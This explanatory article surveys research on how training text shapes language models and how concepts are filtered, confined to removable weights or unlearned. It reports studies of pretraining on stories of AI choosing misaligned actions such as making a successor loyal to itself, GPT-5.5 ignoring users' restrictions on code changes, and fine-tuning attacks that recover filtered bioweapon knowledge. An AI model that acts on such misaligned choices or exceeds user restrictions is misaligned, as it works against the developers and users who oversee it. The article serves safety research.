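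When the researchers averaged the activity over all tokens, the concept stayed detectable in nearly every layer, which is less surprising because the average includes the forbidden word itself. The results were similar when the ban described the concept without naming it, so the effect doesn't depend on the exact word. Answers written under a ban were also closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than answers to unrelated prompts were. Someone told to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives might likewise bring up chopping boards.

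Image models are less able to process a "not". *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) shows pictures from Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3 that contain a pink elephant, a white bear or a gorilla, although the prompt specified that the animal could not be seen. Adding the animal as a negative prompt didn't keep it out, probably for the same reason that negative prompts worked poorly against characters named in the user's own prompt. The paper shows selected failures and doesn't report how often they occur.

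Newer chatbots can also follow an instruction too closely. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name*, reports complaints that ChatGPT had stopped using people's names unless they asked it to. OpenAI acknowledged that it had overcorrected after telling an earlier model to use names less often. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 ignored users' restrictions on code changes more often than GPT-5.4 did in tests on internal coding tasks, although nearly all the misbehaviour in those tests was minor.

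### Text about AI in pretraining

Developers worry less about a word like "goblin" than about dispositions, such as a readiness to deceive people or resist being shut down, which a model could express in any words. Pretraining data contain many descriptions of AI systems that do these things, in fiction, news and research on AI safety. A model that learns to continue such text might also learn that this is how an AI assistant behaves.

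Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model trained on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most text about AI using a list of blocked terms. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus about 5.5 billion tokens (1% of the total) of synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The systems chose the misaligned action, the one that went against their developers' intentions, in one set of documents and the aligned action in the other.

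The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions that described a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts, and the synthetic documents covered similar scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

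| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding aligned examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the questions that had no matching documents. Adding misaligned examples had a small effect that didn't carry over. The ordinary text may already have contained so many stories of dangerous AI that adding more taught the model little, but the experiment didn't test this.

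With two options, a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time, so scores of 45% and 51% could come from a model with hardly any preference. The small increase from misaligned examples is weaker evidence that text about AI can shape a model's choices than the results for aligned examples and for filtering.

Tice and colleagues tested only one amount of synthetic text spread throughout pretraining, so they didn't measure how the effect grows with the share of synthetic text. In some models, they instead added only about 500 million tokens of it, less than 0.1% of the total, near the end. This changed the base models' answers more than spreading ten times as much text over the whole of training did. In the Hubble experiments, models also remembered inserted passages best when the copies came last.

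All the models then received the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 4 billion tokens and a round of preference tuning. Both stages included safety examples, but these were mostly about misuse by users rather than deception or power-seeking by AI. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action in 34% of cases, and the model trained with added aligned examples chose it in 9%. Without that prompt, the rate for the model with aligned examples was 13.2%, slightly higher than before post-training. The rate was 15.2% for a model that saw the aligned examples only in the final billion tokens of pretraining.

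The effect of the misaligned examples did not survive in the same way. When they were spread throughout pretraining, the post-trained model was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, with or without the system prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing a bad behaviour early may make it easier for post-training to target. Misaligned examples added late did leave a lasting increase in misalignment. Elasticity, which ties persistence to the amount of data behind a behaviour, would not predict a more lasting effect from a tenth of the text.

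Training on aligned examples lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. It also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more broadly.

Tice and colleagues used small models and trained only one for each condition. Their test, a choice between two written options, measures what a model expects an AI assistant to do, which may differ from what it would do over a long task with real tools. Their post-training also did not include the extensive reinforcement learning that commercial models now receive, which is the stage at which GPT-5.4 developed its habit of mentioning goblins.

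### From facts to behaviours

Research on facts relies heavily on counting. Researchers can insert 64 copies of a biography or look up how often "Beijing" occurs near "China", but no such count exists for deception. OpenAI could trace the goblins partly because "goblin" is a distinctive word that chatbots seldom need, so an increase was easy to measure and link to one personality. If the same reward had made the model slightly more flattering, the change would have spread across thousands of ordinary words. Filtering is difficult for the same reason. To remove text about AI, Tice and colleagues had to discard 9.3% of the pretraining data, including much that was unrelated to misbehaviour.

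Repeating a fact in the training data makes a model more likely to produce it, but in the goblin loop the model's output came first, and reusing that output made the word frequent in later training data. A common habit is therefore not evidence of duplication in pretraining, and removing duplicate web pages would not have prevented this one.

It is also doubtful that frequency protects behaviours from later training as it seems to protect facts from unlearning. When Tice and colleagues spread extra examples of misaligned AI through pretraining, post-training could correct the resulting model more easily. This may be because clear examples of bad behaviour help a model separate it from good behaviour, much as an uneven start to pretraining separated the two copying tasks in Bruijns and colleagues' experiment. Nobody has shown that this happened in Tice and colleagues' models.

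Some habits may nevertheless come from pretraining and return in situations like those where people display them. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) describes a study by the firm Vals of 102 models. Most never swore, but models trained after July 2026 did so more often than earlier ones. The swearing was almost always in the reasoning that models write before an answer, so a test of final answers alone would have found almost none. Attempts that contained swearing succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% for all attempts. Connor Frank, who wrote the study, suspects that models get stuck more often on harder training tasks and then return to the language of frustrated people, but he says the cause is not fully understood.

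## Keeping a concept out during training

A developer who knows before pretraining that a model shouldn't learn a concept can use data filtering to remove it from the training data, as Tice and colleagues did with most text about AI. Filtering aims to leave the model nothing to learn the concept from, while deduplication only reduces the number of repeated copies, and undoing the largest weight changes only limits how far a surprising text's influence spreads. Two other approaches let the model train on the unwanted text. In one, the developer confines what the model learns from that text to certain weights and later deletes them. In the other, the developer makes the model unlearn the concept, then trains a new model on its outputs.

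### Filtering out a subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". A language model had compiled the blocklist from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than 90% of documents passed the search. A small classifier then checked the rest and discarded only those that were actually about the subject. Because it processed so few documents, the classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

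The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document that matched the blocklist, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, they used the classifier in the final stage and discarded 5.0% of that stage's documents. Neither version noticeably lowered scores on unrelated tests.

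They compared these models with unfiltered ones that had undergone circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text. Before any further training, the two approaches worked about equally well. The filtered models then resisted 10,000 updates on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject, over ten times as much as existing post-training methods could withstand. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. Since ordinary articles teach little about bioweapons, the circuit-broken models must have kept most of that knowledge in their weights.

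O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 updates is not many, because anyone who can run a hundred can run thousands. They think good training text would be harder for an attacker to get. The collection they used cost more than $200,000 to make and test.

Models trained on filtered data still did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer, while models with circuit breaking did not. Combining the two methods gave broader protection, but no model withstood both fine-tuning and such a passage.

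The researchers also added deliberately false biology to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the removed subject, perhaps because the models learned enough of the vocabulary to guess better.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that further training reversed the effects of filtering relatively easily in models of protein sequences. Filtering also seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model can pick up something like rudeness almost anywhere. By that reasoning, a famous character is harder to filter out than a laboratory technique, because he too is mentioned almost everywhere.

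### Larger models and finer filters

Removing a whole document because of one unwanted sentence also discards its useful text, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to keep medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A classifier marked the medical tokens. In the more effective version of the method, they replaced those tokens with a placeholder and didn't train the model to predict anything at those positions.

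They measured the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = computing power used to train the filtered model ÷ computing power an unfiltered model needs for the same loss on medical text

For the largest models, removing whole documents caused a slowdown by a factor of about 30, and removing tokens caused one of more than 7,000. The model trained with tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but did not do noticeably worse on science questions outside biology and medicine.

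Both kinds of filtering were more effective in larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend for document filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, although they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. They suggest that small models learn mostly general language, which they can learn from any text, while larger models also learn details found only in text on the subject.

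The trend might not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model could learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses. The near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed also suggests that a few examples could be enough. Rathi and Radford also randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold for removal can compensate, but it also removes more of the text the model needs to learn other subjects.

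### What a filter leaves of a common concept

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that a biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the documents it was looking for, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were about the subject. Suppose a filter for fictional characters is equally accurate, and each mention of a character is on a separate page. The table compares an obscure character with a famous one.

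| | 1,000 mentions | 10 million mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions missed (2%) | 20 | 200,000 |
| Pages discarded | about 2,200 | about 22 million |
| Discarded pages that don't mention the character | about 1,250 | about 12.5 million |
| Highest miss rate that leaves 200 mentions or fewer | 20% | 0.002% |

The last row uses the lower end of Verma and colleagues' threshold for image models, which is 200 to 600 pictures. That threshold may not apply to text, but it illustrates how much harder the famous character is to filter out. A filter for that character can miss only one mention in 50,000, while a crude filter is enough for the obscure one.

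Assuming the same miss rate for both characters understates how much material about the famous one gets past the filter. Pages about an obscure character mostly give the name, and a distinctive name like "Luffy" is easy to search for. Mario also turns up in lists of Halloween costumes, jokes about plumbers and the backgrounds of photographs whose captions don't mention him. Brief mentions can add up. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some French from English documents that occasionally quoted a few words of it.

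The remaining text can let a model infer what the filter removed. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a language model only on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it. This suggests that deleting every statement that Paris is the capital of France would not stop a model from inferring it if the training data still included train timetables, news reports and biographies of French presidents. However, the model already knew about Paris from pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could reconstruct a place it had never read about.

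Removing every page that mentions a single character discards little text. At 1,000 tokens a page, 22 million pages contain 22 billion tokens, less than 0.4% of the 5.9 trillion used to pretrain Olmo 3. Removing a hundred characters of this size could discard up to 38%, if their pages didn't overlap. The loss would also be uneven, since a model trained without any page that mentions Mario would know little about the history of video games. Removing only the tokens that name him would keep most of that text, but the remaining sentences about a plumber who rescues a princess would still describe him.

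Filtering one concept out of an image collection can affect related concepts. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation by Text-to-Image Models* (2025) examines the effect of removing all pictures of children from the training data. This also removes many pictures of mothers and playgrounds, and can make the model worse at drawing them or change how they look.

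### Confining a concept to removable weights

Gradient routing avoids throwing pages away. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply each weight's gradient by a mask that depends on the training example:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × mask × gradient

A weight learns from an example as usual if its mask is 1 and doesn't change if its mask is 0. In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from stories that mentioned forests or trees. They added extra neurons to some layers and trained the model so that words in those stories mainly changed these neurons. After training, they deleted the extra neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage.

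When every tree story was labelled, filtering was more durable. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering, even after the researchers retrained the model on 64 tree stories. They attribute this to what they call absorption. Once the extra neurons can predict words about trees, they also help with unlabelled tree stories, so the other weights have less left to learn.

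Absorption can also draw in concepts related to the target. In a larger model, Cloud and colleagues confined training on the word "California" to one number in the model's internal activity. Afterwards, the words most closely tied to that number included "Sacramento", but also "Oregon", "Texas" and "Florida". This helps catch related mentions that nobody labelled, but it also suggests that deleting Mario's weights could damage what the model knows about Luigi or Sonic.

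Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject and treats the training data in three ways:

| Training text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled as wanted | All except reserved | All except reserved |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

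The developer trains the model on wanted text with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The researchers tested this on a model with 64 million weights that learned from stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. They call this ratio leakage:

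leakage = 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from every example the filter misses. Leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest was tiny by current standards.

At 0.7% leakage, the famous character's 200,000 missed mentions would have the effect of about 1,300 mentions. That is a large improvement, but it is still above Verma and colleagues' threshold. Leakage would probably be higher for a character than for Spanish, because almost every word in a page about Mario also occurs elsewhere, while Spanish has many words that English text rarely uses.

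A second, more realistic test used English Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia's own topic labels to confine biology in a model with 254 million weights. They then trained the model further on a mixture that was half biology, and measured how much of this training it took for the loss on biology to match an ordinary model's.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million |
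| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking was as durable as the strict filter and kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects, but it lowered general performance to that of an ordinary model trained with 5% or 6% less computing power. The lower performance may explain some of masking's small advantage over the milder filter, since a weaker model relearns more slowly.

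Roland and colleagues gave each of several subjects its own removable module, so that one training run could produce models with different combinations of knowledge. In their main test, filtering the data needed a separate run for each of the five models. Both methods left a great deal of knowledge in place when half of the data had no labels. Removing a module left the model about as good at the subject as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while filtering left it about as good as one 85% of the way through.

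The modules worked with up to 20 topics in a test on children's stories, far fewer than the characters a studio might want removed. The developer also has to choose the topics before training starts. Roland and colleagues note that nobody knows how post-training affects the separation, and that no method can cleanly separate abilities that overlap heavily.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the idea to reinforcement learning. When a detector flags an unintended behaviour, a double-strength update changes only a removable part of the model. A developer could in principle confine a habit like the goblins this way, though only after someone had noticed it and built a detector.

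### Distilling a model after unlearning

Distillation trains a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. Developers already use it to make cheaper versions of large models. Lee, Foote and colleagues showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) that distillation can also turn suppression into something closer to removal.

Researchers trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until their outputs were nearly identical, even on Korean text. By any test of its output, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English model. A third model, which started from random weights and was also trained to imitate the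 English model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English model did.

The two students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference must have come from their starting weights. Imitating the teacher had hidden the bilingual model's knowledge without erasing it. The fresh student started without that knowledge and learned almost none of it from the teacher's outputs.

In practice, there is no English-only teacher, so Lee and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher. A fresh student trained to imitate it was much harder to retrain on the removed subject than the unlearned model itself, and sometimes almost as hard as a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on how well the unlearning had worked. One test aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The unlearning method that started with the worst balance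 between removing and keeping skills also produced the weakest student.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

student's starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

When α is 0, the student's weights don't change, and when α and β are both 1, the student starts from scratch. For example, with α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.8 combined with a noise value of 0.5 becomes 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.35. Damaging the student more made the removed knowledge harder to recover, but the damage took longer to repair.

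At its strongest, this method was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% as much computing power. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. But the original model has to exist first, so a developer starting from nothing would need the computing power of 1.6 to 1.8 training runs instead of one. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, a much shorter repair lowered the score on a general-knowledge test by almost 5%, and other unlearning methods had a similar trade-off.

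Distillation can fail to remove an overrepresented concept because the teacher may still produce it. If the teacher fails questions about a person but can still complete the person's biography, as in Krishnan and colleagues' experiment, a student trained on those completions will learn the facts again. The teacher would also have to stop producing Mario for every indirect anchor before distillation could remove him. Lee and colleagues tested languages, arithmetic and hazardous knowledge, but did not compare rare and frequent facts.

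### When to suppress a concept later

Removing text does more harm as training grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that the best filter for a language model can be no filter when computing power is plentiful and data are limited. That result concerns quality filters, which discard text that seems poor, but it suggests that large models can also benefit from pages that a filter for Mario would discard by mistake.

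One compromise is to filter the data and also suppress the subject during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of a text collection, then took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents every 50 training updates. They measured how many tokens of medical papers a model then needed to match the loss on such papers of a model trained on unfiltered data. A model with 1 billion weights needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone and 0.15 million after filtering followed by unlearning. General performance hardly changed, but performance on biology fell.

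This is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of what the model had trained on. The figure for filtering alone is also far lower than the 85 million tokens in the Wikipedia test. The way relearning was measured probably explains much of the gap. Medical papers have a distinctive style that a model can learn from a few examples, while Wikipedia's biology articles are written much like its other articles. A model may therefore match the loss on medical papers with much less training than it would need to relearn medicine.

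Developers often have no chance to filter a character out of the training data. A studio may complain about him after the model's release, when retraining without him would cost as much as the original training. The developer may also want the model to retain information about him. A chatbot should be able to answer who created Mario, and an image generator trained without images of him can't recognize when a prompt describes him. In such cases, suppressing the character in the model's output is the right approach. For image generators, combining prompt rewriting with negative prompts is often enough, and it requires no change to the training data.

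Suppression offers little protection once people can train the model further, as the books recovered from GPT-4o showed. Filtering and removable weights are worth the extra effort mainly for open models and for knowledge that would be dangerous for anyone to have. Such knowledge is usually much rarer in the training data than Mario.

Developers can also combine the methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates and near-duplicates, filtering out sexual content and personal data, and then training a separate safety model. The developers distilled the behaviour of that model and of a more capable teacher into the final model.
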